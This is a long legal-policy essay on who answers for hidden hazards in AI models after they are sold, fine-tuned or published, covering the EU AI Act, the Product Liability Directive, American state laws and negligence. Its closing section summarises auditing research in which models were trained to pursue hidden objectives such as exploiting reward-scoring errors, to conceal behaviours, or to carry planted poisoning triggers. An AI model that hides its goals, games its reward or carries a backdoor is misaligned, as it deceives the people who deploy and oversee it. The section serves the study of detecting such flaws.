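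These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

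The one-third test seems not to have changed in 2026. The Commission's published answers still gave that figure in April. The Commission's page dates the general-purpose guidelines to July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 2026, which could suggest a new version, but it describes no change to the threshold.

### Article 25 and high-risk systems

For high-risk systems, the rule on modifiers is in the Act itself. Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, user or other third party becomes the provider if it:

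- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The first provider then stops counting as the provider of that particular system. It still has to cooperate and supply the information and technical access that the new provider needs, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A dissolved company can't do any of this, and Article 25 doesn't assign these duties to anyone else.

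Before selling a system, a provider checks that it meets the Act's requirements, which is called a conformity assessment. A substantial modification is a later change that the provider did not foresee in that assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses videos. Together, those changes probably make the retailer the provider.

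Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the software every year on its latest applications, which could slightly alter how it treats different groups. Or it might lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor supplied. The classification depends largely on which changes the vendor planned for in its assessment. Customers who retrain the software are protected if the vendor planned for annual retraining, but the burden stays with them if the assessment was narrow.

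The rule on changes of purpose can apply to people who have not altered the software. Hacker and Holweg think that a company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system if its personnel department uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates, even if staff check the results by hand. CERRE is less sure about milder uses, such as summarising CVs, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

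Draft guidance that the Commission published in May 2026 could move some of that burden back to the original provider. According to Mayer Brown, the draft treats high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not exclude those uses. The provider would then already have high-risk duties, and a customer that used the system to screen job candidates would not have changed its purpose. If the provider's terms excluded recruitment, the customer could be responsible instead.

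CERRE also describes a hospital where four AI systems from different vendors pass information to one another. The first estimates how risky an operation will be, and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise the alarm on the ward. The first vendor updates its system to make it more accurate for elderly patients, as its assessment allowed. The alarm system now receives scores it was never tested on and may miss a patient who is getting worse. The vendor's update caused the problem but doesn't count as a substantial modification, so a rule that holds the modifier responsible would apply to no one.

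The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Systems already in service on those dates are exempt unless someone significantly changes their design. This gives the new owner of an old system a reason to leave it unchanged, even if it has flaws.

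Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. The AI Office was still developing them in June 2026.

### When the provider itself is sold

Article 25 does not mention mergers, asset sales or insolvency, so the effect of a deal depends on how it fits the general definitions. After a share purchase, the same company remains the provider. After a merger, the surviving company normally takes over the provider's duties under national company law.

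The buyer's position is less certain in an asset purchase. A buyer that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes the provider under Article 25, but that rule does not cover general-purpose models. Hacker and Holweg would extend it to them by analogy, because a company that puts its reputation behind a model should accept the accompanying duties. In their example, a firm called Prompt Company offers an existing model to its staff as "PromptCompany-GPT". They suggest that the firm could avoid the duties by choosing an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". That option is easy to use and makes the rule less useful for safety, since the model is equally dangerous under either name.

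The guidelines also treat a provider's own changes differently from other parties' changes. If the original provider trains a model further, the Commission regards the result as the same model, and the provider must keep its records up to date. Another party that changes the model becomes its provider only if the change is significant. Suppose a buyer retrains a model with 10 per cent of its original compute. If the buyer bought the developer's shares, the developer remains the provider and must document the new training. If it bought only the weights, the retraining falls well below the one-third threshold, and the old provider may no longer exist. The buyer could argue that it neither developed the model nor significantly changed it, and a general-purpose model used by thousands of people might then have no provider.

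A regulator would probably resist that conclusion, and a court might accept the analogy with branding. It would be simpler to write a rule for transfers, as New York's legislature once did.

### Adding a review of consequences

Hacker and Holweg begin with a gap in the compute test. Someone could fine-tune one of the most capable models on posts from a hate forum using little compute. If that person were not a provider, nobody would have a duty under the Act to assess the new version, because the original developer did not make it and may not know it exists.

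One option would be to treat every instance of fine-tuning as substantial until tests show that the risks have not changed. Hacker and Holweg think this fits the Act's purpose but asks too much of small firms. They propose keeping the one-third compute threshold and adding a consequence scan, a structured review of who could be hurt and how. The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers rank possible failures by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect they are. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the compute threshold or if the scan revealed a major new risk.

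In one of their cases, a company trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, but the training leaves out psychological warning signs, and the chatbot sometimes gives suicidal advice. The training might use too little compute to count under the Commission's test, though later training of this kind may have taken 40 per cent of the total for OpenAI's o1 model. Under their own test, the company would typically be a provider however much compute the training used, unless tests showed that the risks had stayed the same. This is because such training can change how the model treats a vulnerable user.

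In another case, a factory maintenance assistant retrieves answers from a set of documents, some of them out of date, and a worker gets hurt. A scan would reveal that faulty instructions could kill someone, yet Hacker and Holweg would not make the company a provider of the model. The model worked properly, and the usual evaluations would have compared its answers with the same outdated documents. Hacker and Holweg would leave the case to negligence law, which gives the company a reason to choose the right documents. They make an exception for catastrophic risks, such as those at a nuclear plant.

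The test is better than compute alone at finding dangerous changes, but it is less predictable. The modifier does the scan itself and has fewer duties if it finds nothing. What counts as a "major" risk is open to argument, and the maintenance case shows that a risk of death does not always qualify. The proposed intermediate duties would make the result matter less. A substantial modifier would assess the risks before release without taking on all of a full provider's duties, and a minor modifier would only review the consequences and keep records.

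A company that counts as a provider under either test takes on duties and can be fined, but this does not compensate anyone who was hurt. Hacker and Holweg expect judges to consult the Act's duties when deciding whether a company was careless. They also argue that breaking the Act could directly support a claim in countries such as Germany, where people can claim damages for breach of a law meant to protect them. The EU's Product Liability Directive has its own rule for companies that substantially modify a product.

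### American laws on new owners and modifiers

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, explicitly covered changes of ownership. It imposed safety duties on "large developers", defined as those that had trained a frontier model (one of the most powerful kind) and spent more than $100 million on training compute. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in the model, including the right to resell it, and kept none, the recipient counted as the large developer from then on.

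The clause would have closed the gap that an asset purchase leaves in Europe, but only for complete transfers. Microsoft's non-exclusive licence from Inflection would not have triggered it, nor would an open release, because the developer keeps its rights in both cases. The clause also concerned duties after the transfer and did not make the buyer pay for earlier harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it to resemble a Californian law, with a start date of 1 January 2027. The clause is therefore more useful as a drafting example than as a guide to the law in December 2026.

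California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and reserves the heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that only buys the weights appears to fall outside this definition because it has not trained anything. It is less clear whether the law covers a company that modifies a model, because the 10²⁶ figure includes both the original training and any later fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model. If that means a modifier must count another company's training as its own, even light fine-tuning of a very large model could bring the modifier under the law. A developer covered by the law must publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of its model.

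Colorado's AI Act of 2024 concerned discrimination by systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. The original Act counted anyone who "intentionally and substantially modifies" a system as a developer. A modification was substantial if it was deliberate and created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. This test is close to Hacker and Holweg's idea because it depends on the risk, not the amount of computation. In 2025 the legislature postponed the Act before it took effect, while lawmakers debated a narrower replacement.

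None of these state laws was written to compensate people injured by chatbots. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. A company that deploys somebody else's system could be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modifies the system or deliberately misuses it.

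State laws also face opposition from the White House. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposal for federal legislation to override them. An executive order can't override a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

### The case for the view, and who would bear the cost

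The strongest reason to hold the modifier responsible is its control over the changed model. The modifier decides what the new training data contains, who can use the model and when to switch it off, and it can read the complaints. The developer of a general chat model may never learn that a clinic has adapted it to advise patients, and could hardly test for every such use. Hacker and Holweg accept that the original developer generally should not be liable for risks that come only from how a customer applies its model, provided it gave adequate instructions and warnings.

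The view is also practical for an injured person, because the modifier is often the company she dealt with and may still be in business after the developer has closed.

But a model can have thousands of modifiers, and many of them are small. Suppose the original developer could find a flaw by spending $1 million on tests. If it doesn't, and 1,000 modifiers each spend $20,000 looking for it, they spend $20 million in total, and some will still miss it. Hacker and Holweg similarly defend duties for original developers because one company acting at the source saves a thousand others from having to act. They would simplify compliance for small firms without reducing those firms' liability.

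The reply is that those 1,000 modifiers are looking for different things. One is checking advice about medicines and another is checking homework help, and the developer's million dollars would not cover every use. This is a good reason to make modifiers test for the uses they choose, but a much weaker reason to make them pay for a flaw that the model already had, that fine-tuning did not worsen, and that they had no practical way of finding.

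The view can also discourage repairs. A company that retrains a model heavily to stop it giving dangerous advice may become a provider, while a competitor that does nothing about such advice does not. As a partial answer, Hacker and Holweg would treat a change as insubstantial if it makes the model safer in the ways that matter most for its purpose, even if it worsens one lesser risk. The one-third indicator has no exception for repairs, although a modifier could argue that its change was not significant.

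Companies can adjust some of this by contract. A developer that licenses a model to a large customer can agree with that customer on who does the testing and who covers which losses. A hobbyist or start-up that downloads open weights has no chance to negotiate these terms.

The argument is therefore convincing for hazards that the modifier created or made worse. But when a latent hazard passes through fine-tuning unchanged, the modifier is in much the same position as any other recipient, and having changed something else is a poor reason to single it out.

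### Companies A, B and C

Company C's modification used 1 per cent of the original model's training compute, so under the Commission's guidelines the company is almost certainly not the provider of the modified model. It is still the provider of the chat service built on that model. For an ordinary chatbot, the provider's main duty is to tell people they are talking to an AI.

The result could change if C had turned the model into a tool for ranking job applicants. From December 2027, Article 25 would make C the provider of a high-risk system, however little C had trained the model, and C would need information about the model that A can no longer give. C could also become the provider of the whole model under the guidelines if A and B had offered it only outside the EU, the licence clearly excluded use in the EU, and C then launched its service there.

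Under Hacker and Holweg's approach, whether C counts as a provider would depend on how it trained the model. If C trained it on recipes and the flaw concerned advice about medicines, a consequence scan would probably find no major new risk from the change. If C rewarded the model for agreeing with distressed users, C would probably be a provider despite the 1 per cent.

B changed nothing, so a rule about modification does not apply to it. B might still count as a provider by analogy if it released the model under its own name. The American state laws would probably not apply either, because A's training used a hundredth of California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Colorado's original Act did not cover a general chat service.

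The injured user still needs a way to claim compensation. If C's fine-tuning made the flaw worse, C is the right defendant on this view and may be able to pay. If C left the flaw unchanged, a strict version of the view makes C pay for A's mistake because C changed something else, while a version limited to what C changed leaves the user with nobody to sue.

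## The view that the original developer should keep answering

On this view, a company that trains a model remains responsible for the hazards it built in, even after it sells the model, publishes it or lets others fine-tune it. Buyers and modifiers may also be responsible, but an injured person can still seek redress from the original developer.

The original developer chose the training data, decided which answers to reward, and saw which tests the model failed before release. Later holders know these things only if the developer tells them. The developer can also correct a flaw once, in the original model, instead of leaving everyone who modifies the model to look for it. It also has good reason to expect others to modify the model, since companies publish weights so that others can adapt them, and some sell fine-tuning as a service.

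The view needs a limit, though. Few people would make a developer pay for harm caused by a clinic training an otherwise sound model on false medical data. Responsibility is harder to assign when somebody strips out a model's safety training. The developer could foresee that someone would try, but someone else did it, and the developer's licence may have forbidden it.

### What the EU directive covers

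The law closest to this view is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853). It imposes strict liability, like the 1985 directive it replaces, and EU states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026.

Software is a product under the new directive, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, list AI systems as an example and treat their providers as manufacturers. Chatbot companies in Europe can therefore no longer argue that they supply only a service.

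Developers may also argue that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old product liability directive, that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's dangerous advice is also information in a sense. The argument looks weak under the new directive because, according to its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But no court has yet applied the new directive to a chatbot. The directive also refers to AI systems and not to models, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers bare weights that nobody has built into a system.

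Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data not used for work. A teenager could claim for a depressive illness that a chatbot caused, but a job applicant whom a biased system rejected could not claim for the rejection, at least under this directive.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including predictable misuse by children. A warning does not make a defective product safe, so a notice telling users not to rely on a chatbot would not be enough by itself.

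For a latent hazard, the most important defence is that nobody could have discovered it. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the company knew, so a developer gains nothing by failing to look. This improves on the bankruptcy notice rules, which can favour a seller that tested little. EU states may keep older laws that deny this defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Someone hurt by an undiscoverable flaw might therefore recover damages in Finland but not in Germany.

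Courts can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant makes a plausible case, and they presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals mention having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as one such difficulty. These rules help less after a model has changed hands, because a defendant has to produce only the evidence it has, and the training records may have disappeared with the developer.

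Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

### Control after release

A ladder manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the ladder left the factory. Software manufacturers often can't, because they may still control the product. Under the directive, a manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, directly or through someone else. During that time it is liable for defects caused by its updates, by a lack of updates needed for safety, or by substantial modifications it made or authorised. It has no general duty to issue updates, and it is not responsible if a customer fails to install one.

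A latent hazard was in the model from the start, so the developer could not have used the ladder manufacturer's defence. Control still matters because it affects which date a court uses to judge whether anyone could have found the flaw. Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in 2027, researchers publish a test that would expose its flaw in 2029, and the flaw injures someone in 2030. The developer can't call the flaw undiscoverable if it still runs the chatbot in 2030, but it probably can if it lost control in 2027.

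It is unclear when a developer's control over published weights ends. The developer can post a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. If control ends on publication, the legal standard for a developer that publishes its weights is scientific knowledge at the time of publication, while the standard for one that hosts its model is current knowledge. That would reward companies for publishing a model and then forgetting about it.

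A claimant might instead argue that the word "authorised" keeps every modification within the developer's control, because an open licence expressly permits anyone to modify the model. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to another company's component merely by making it technically possible to add one. A court would probably treat modifications similarly, though written permission goes further than technical possibility.

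### When another company changes the model

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer too. Product-safety law decides what is substantial if it sets a threshold. Otherwise the change has to meet two conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
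- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one, or increases the risk.

Hacker and Holweg want liability to match the AI Act, so that a modifier that becomes a provider under either the one-third threshold or their own risk-based test also becomes a manufacturer. That would be simpler for companies, but the Commission wrote its threshold to decide who must do the paperwork and testing, not who must pay compensation.

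The modifier has a defence if it proves that the defect lay in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This works well for a car, where a garage that fits a larger engine does not have to pay for a faulty seat belt. It is much less clear what counts as a part of a neural network. Full fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, and even the few numbers that low-rank adaptation adds can influence any answer. If a "part" means a set of weights, few modifiers could use the defence. It would make more sense to compare behaviour. A company that retrained a chatbot on recipes could then show that the chatbot's dangerous advice about medicines had not changed.

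The defence also seems not to cover many of the companies that need it. It protects someone who modifies a product, but a company that builds its own product from another company's model is the manufacturer of the new product and is liable for defective components it chose to include. A start-up that puts a downloaded model into its own app may be liable for the model's original flaws, even if it did not change the weights.

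| Party | When it is liable | Defence most likely to matter for a latent hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the finished product, or a company that puts its name on it | The product is defective | Nobody could have discovered the flaw |
| Developer of a model inside someone else's product | The model is defective and makes the product defective | The product's design, or its manufacturer's instructions, caused the defect |
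| Substantial modifier | The modified product is defective | The flaw lay in a part it did not affect |
| Importer, if the manufacturer is outside the EU | The product or component is defective | Nobody could have discovered the flaw |
| Distributor | No liable party in the EU can be identified, and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month | It did not supply the product |

If several of these parties are liable for the same injury, their liability is joint and several, as under Superfund. An outsider's contribution to the harm, such as exploiting a security flaw, does not reduce the parties' liability. A contract can't limit what a company owes an injured person, though a small software firm can get its business customer to waive the right to recover from the firm.

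### The exemption for free and open-source software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting software on an open repository is not commercial in itself, and supply by a non-profit usually is not either. Supply becomes commercial if the supplier charges a price or takes users' personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

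Companies can't rely on the exemption just because they charge nothing, since free supply can still be commercial. The recitals give the example of products handed out in a sponsorship campaign. A university that publishes weights for other researchers is probably exempt, while a technology company that publishes them to bring customers to its cloud service probably isn't, though courts will have to decide which releases count as commercial.

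If a manufacturer builds exempt software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the software's developer, is liable for the software's defects. A patient hurt by a medical app could therefore sue the app's maker over a flaw in a university's model. A student who downloaded the same model and ran it at home would have no claim against anyone under the directive.

### Old products and late states

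Products that went on the market before 9 December 2026 remain covered by the 1985 directive. Reed Smith notes that a correction to the text moved the starting point by one day, so the new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December. It was never clear whether the old directive covered software, which was one reason for replacing it.

A chatbot launched in 2025 would normally stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification makes it a new product on the day of the change, even if the change comes from an update or the system's own continuous learning. A major improvement could therefore bring an old chatbot under the stricter law, which gives its owner another reason not to improve it.

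By August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law, according to Reed Smith. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. In Germany, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that the law had passed that week. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) confirms that the law will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

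Austria is likely to miss the deadline for writing the directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026) pointed out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that parliament still had no government bill five days before the deadline. An EU directive does not normally bind private companies until a state has written it into its own law. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, but they may still be unable to treat a chatbot as a product.

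The Commission once planned to go further. In 2022 it proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over carelessness, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new law that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the Act does not provide compensation, so this reply does not answer the complaint about it.

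### Negligence in American law

The United States has no general law like the EU directive, so many claims against developers will depend on negligence. Most legal scholars who write about AI liability have preferred another standard, usually a form of strict liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with reservations, as the main basis for claims over foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots.

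One reason is that a flexible standard better suits models with so many uses. Another is that negligence takes account of benefits the developer does not collect. Suppose publishing a model would earn its developer 50, bring everyone else benefits of 400, and cause 100 of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would lose 50 by publishing, so it would keep the model private, even though society would have gained 350. A court applying negligence could find publication reasonable, and the developer would publish. The injured people would then bear the 100 of harm themselves, which is a serious drawback if the benefits go mostly to others.

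A manufacturer can still be liable for negligence after its product is resold. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue Buick after a wheel collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer. Another company had made the wheel, but Buick could have found the weakness by inspecting it. By the same reasoning, a model's developer can owe a duty of care to people it never dealt with, and so can a company that passes on someone else's model without checking it.

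A third party's misuse of a model does not automatically free its developer from liability. A careless act can be a legal cause of harm if it was careless because it risked someone else's wrongdoing. If a developer's tests show that a model is good at writing malicious software and the developer releases it without safeguards, a later cyberattack using the model is foreseeable. A bipartisan group of US senators would go further and impose civil and criminal liability on makers and users of advanced models for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

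American product law often limits manufacturers' liability when someone has altered the product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even if the alteration was foreseeable. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a shop had removed the guard from a meat grinder, the same court ruled that a manufacturer might still have to warn people against removing a guard. Courts in many other states give more weight to whether the manufacturer should have expected the change.

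A model's safety training is a lot like the safety guard on a machine. Under *Robinson*, a developer would have a good defence if somebody else had removed it. Under *Liriano*, the developer might have to warn modifiers that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken it. Such a warning could help a clinic that would otherwise damage the safeguards by accident, but it would not stop a criminal who removes them on purpose.

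Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. The first would widen the developer's duty, so that people could sue over financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. The second borrows the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a jury infer a defect when, for example, a new car's brakes fail. If a model plainly violated legitimate expectations of safety, or did something that would be a crime if a person did it, the claimant could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. This would help someone hurt by a latent hazard, who usually can't tell which test the developer should have run.

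He also warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because what they find can become evidence against them. Society relies heavily on developers to discover them. He therefore wants regulation that lets government bodies or independent experts check how developers investigate and reduce risks, instead of relying only on lawsuits after someone gets hurt.

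### Regulating developers first

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, consider how regulation should deal with downstream developers' modifications to AI models. Their proposals concern safety rules in the EU and UK, not compensation. Downstream developers can raise risk, even by accident, by making a model more capable or weakening its safeguards. The risk is greater if the original model is powerful or its weights are public.

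They compare three policies. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, but there are many of them, from individuals to large corporations, and some lack the information to find or reduce the risks they create. Governments could require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, for instance by adding safeguards or limiting what customers can change. Or governments could pass no new rules, clarify how injury law applies to modifiers and publish voluntary guidance.

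Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for everyone and rules for original developers. They say regulators should watch what modifiers do and impose duties on particular groups that can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Those duties might include testing modified versions for new dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents.

This order makes sense for a powerful model on its developer's own servers, because the developer can refuse a dangerous fine-tuning job. It is less convincing for published weights, where the developer's only limit on modification may be a sentence in the licence. As its authors acknowledge, the proposal may also lead developers to forbid too many changes, because they would be responsible for changes other people make. And if the developer's safeguards fail, a regulator with powers only over developers can't act directly against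 the modifier.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers responsible for lightly modified copies of their models. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" caused critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

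Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that fine-tuned a copy with at least that much compute, and spent more than $10 million doing so, became the developer of a new model. The compute threshold was 30 per cent of the minimum training compute, close to the share that the European Commission later chose, but it did not grow with the original model.

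The bill required developers to take reasonable care, but it did not make them pay for everything a derivative did. Their duty to be able to shut a model down covered only copies they controlled. They also had to take reasonable care that investigators could trace harm back to the model that caused it. The state's attorney general, not the people harmed, would have enforced these duties.

Critics thought that developers would still stop publishing weights, since they could not supervise strangers' changes. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can power a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that lawmakers should regulate the application. The comparison works for uses that somebody else invents, but less well for a model that already contains detailed help for attackers, because the developer supplied that hazard with the model.

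Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a risky setting. His veto message did not settle who should answer for a modified copy.

### The dispute about open release

A developer knows when it publishes a model's weights that it won't be able to recall them. Critics say it is unfair to hold the developer responsible for weights it can't recall. But a drug company can't recall a pill that someone has swallowed, and this is a reason to test the drug properly, not to excuse the company. A cautious developer can first offer the model on its own servers, see what goes wrong, and publish the weights later.

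A more serious worry is that developers might stop publishing their models. Outside researchers can examine open models for hazards, small firms can build on them, and customers can keep using them if the developer fails. A developer that gives weights away receives few of these benefits but could face claims from around the world. The European exemption protects universities and volunteers from such claims, but it probably does not protect the companies that publish the largest open models. A negligence standard protects any developer that took reasonable care, but it leaves people injured by a careful developer's model without compensation from that developer.

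The objection is strongest against liability for what other people add to a model. It is much weaker against liability for a flaw present at publication, which the developer was in the best position to find. Safeguards that anyone can remove fall somewhere in between. A developer that knows someone can remove its safety training in an afternoon should probably assess the model as if it had no such training, at least when the model could help someone cause mass casualties.

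The disclaimers in open licences do not bind an injured person who never accepted the licence, and under the EU directive they have no effect on any injured person's claim. They may still affect which company ultimately pays. A start-up that compensates a user may have given up its right to a contribution from the developer when it downloaded the model.

This view helps injured people least when the developer no longer exists. The directive permits but does not require states to set up compensation schemes for people whose injuries nobody can pay for, preferably without public money. The injured person may still be able to sue an importer or the maker of the finished product, but that relies on a different view of who should answer. A developer that still exists can also be unable to pay, which is a problem for every view that depends on suing one particular company.

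### Companies A, B and C

On this view, Company A is the obvious defendant because it trained the model and introduced the flaw, but it no longer exists. SB 1047 would not have helped the injured user even if it had become law, because Company A's model was far too small for the bill to cover and one person's injury is not a "critical harm" as the bill defines it.

If C launched its service in an EU country after 8 December 2026, and that country has adopted the directive, the user could claim from C without proving that C was careless. C is the manufacturer of the chat service and chose to build it on this model. C can't avoid liability by showing that its fine-tuning left the flaw unchanged, because that defence is for someone who modifies another company's product. In most states, C could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the flaw, but that would be hard if an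 ordinary user came across it in a conversation.

The user might also be able to sue B. B is probably a manufacturer too if it published the weights under its own name to attract business, but it is exempt if it published them as open-source software with no commercial purpose. In the United States, she could argue that B was negligent to publish a model after reading only the records that came with it, much as Buick was negligent to fit a wheel that it had not inspected.

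Suppose instead that A had stayed in business and had sold the model in the EU under the new rules, and that the user's injury cost her €300,000. She could collect the whole amount from A or from C. If C paid, it would have a strong case for recovering most of the money from A, because the flaw was A's. In the original case, A has dissolved and B is exempt, so C pays the full €300,000 and cannot recover any of it from them.

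## Can a buyer find a hidden hazard in a model?

A rule that rewards Companies B and C for searching A's model achieves little if they could not have found the flaw. The EU directive's defence for undiscoverable flaws also depends on whether a flaw could have been found. Researchers have studied this question by hiding something in a model and measuring how often a search finds it.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

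In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

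Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which helped more. A larger test suggests that the weights alone may not help much. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

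The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it could only chat. The best tool, which used a second AI to write many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. That tool does not look inside the model, but it needs more control over the prompt than a public chat app normally gives. Tools that examined the model's internal workings did worse overall, and one cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence that the agent failed to recognise.

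Results varied widely around the averages. The agent reliably identified behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery, just by chatting with the model. The best tool raised the agent's success rate to about 87 per cent on the easiest group of models to audit, but hardly helped on the hardest group.

A buyer would be worse off than the agent in one respect, because the agent knew that every model had something to find and wasn't penalized for wrong guesses. A buyer with ten suspicions would have to investigate all of them, and the model might have no hidden hazard. But the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and could write only about 25,000 tokens, or word fragments. A company spending millions on an acquisition could afford a stronger model and a much longer search.

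### Planted triggers

A planted trigger is harder to find by talking to the model, and the seller may not know about it either. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each, to measure how much tampered text it takes to plant a trigger (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

The training data included 100, 250 or 500 tampered documents. The trigger did not work with 100, but with 250 it reliably made models of every size produce gibberish, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data.

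These models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and gibberish is a fairly harmless result. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Developers collect training data from the public web, where outsiders can post documents, so an honest seller could hand over a complete list of its datasets without either party noticing the problem. Souly and colleagues also note that ordinary evaluations can miss a trigger.

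Several groups published detectors in the second half of 2026, some with impressive results. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan of the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. The scan flagged every model with a planted trigger, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models because they had been through a slightly different training process. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 tampered models in that test.

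Zero false alarms on six clean models is weak evidence, though. A scan that wrongly flagged more than a third of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of clearing all six. For one family of models, the scan's threshold depended on a single clean example. Because the scan examines what fine-tuning changed, it may also miss a trigger that was already in the original model.

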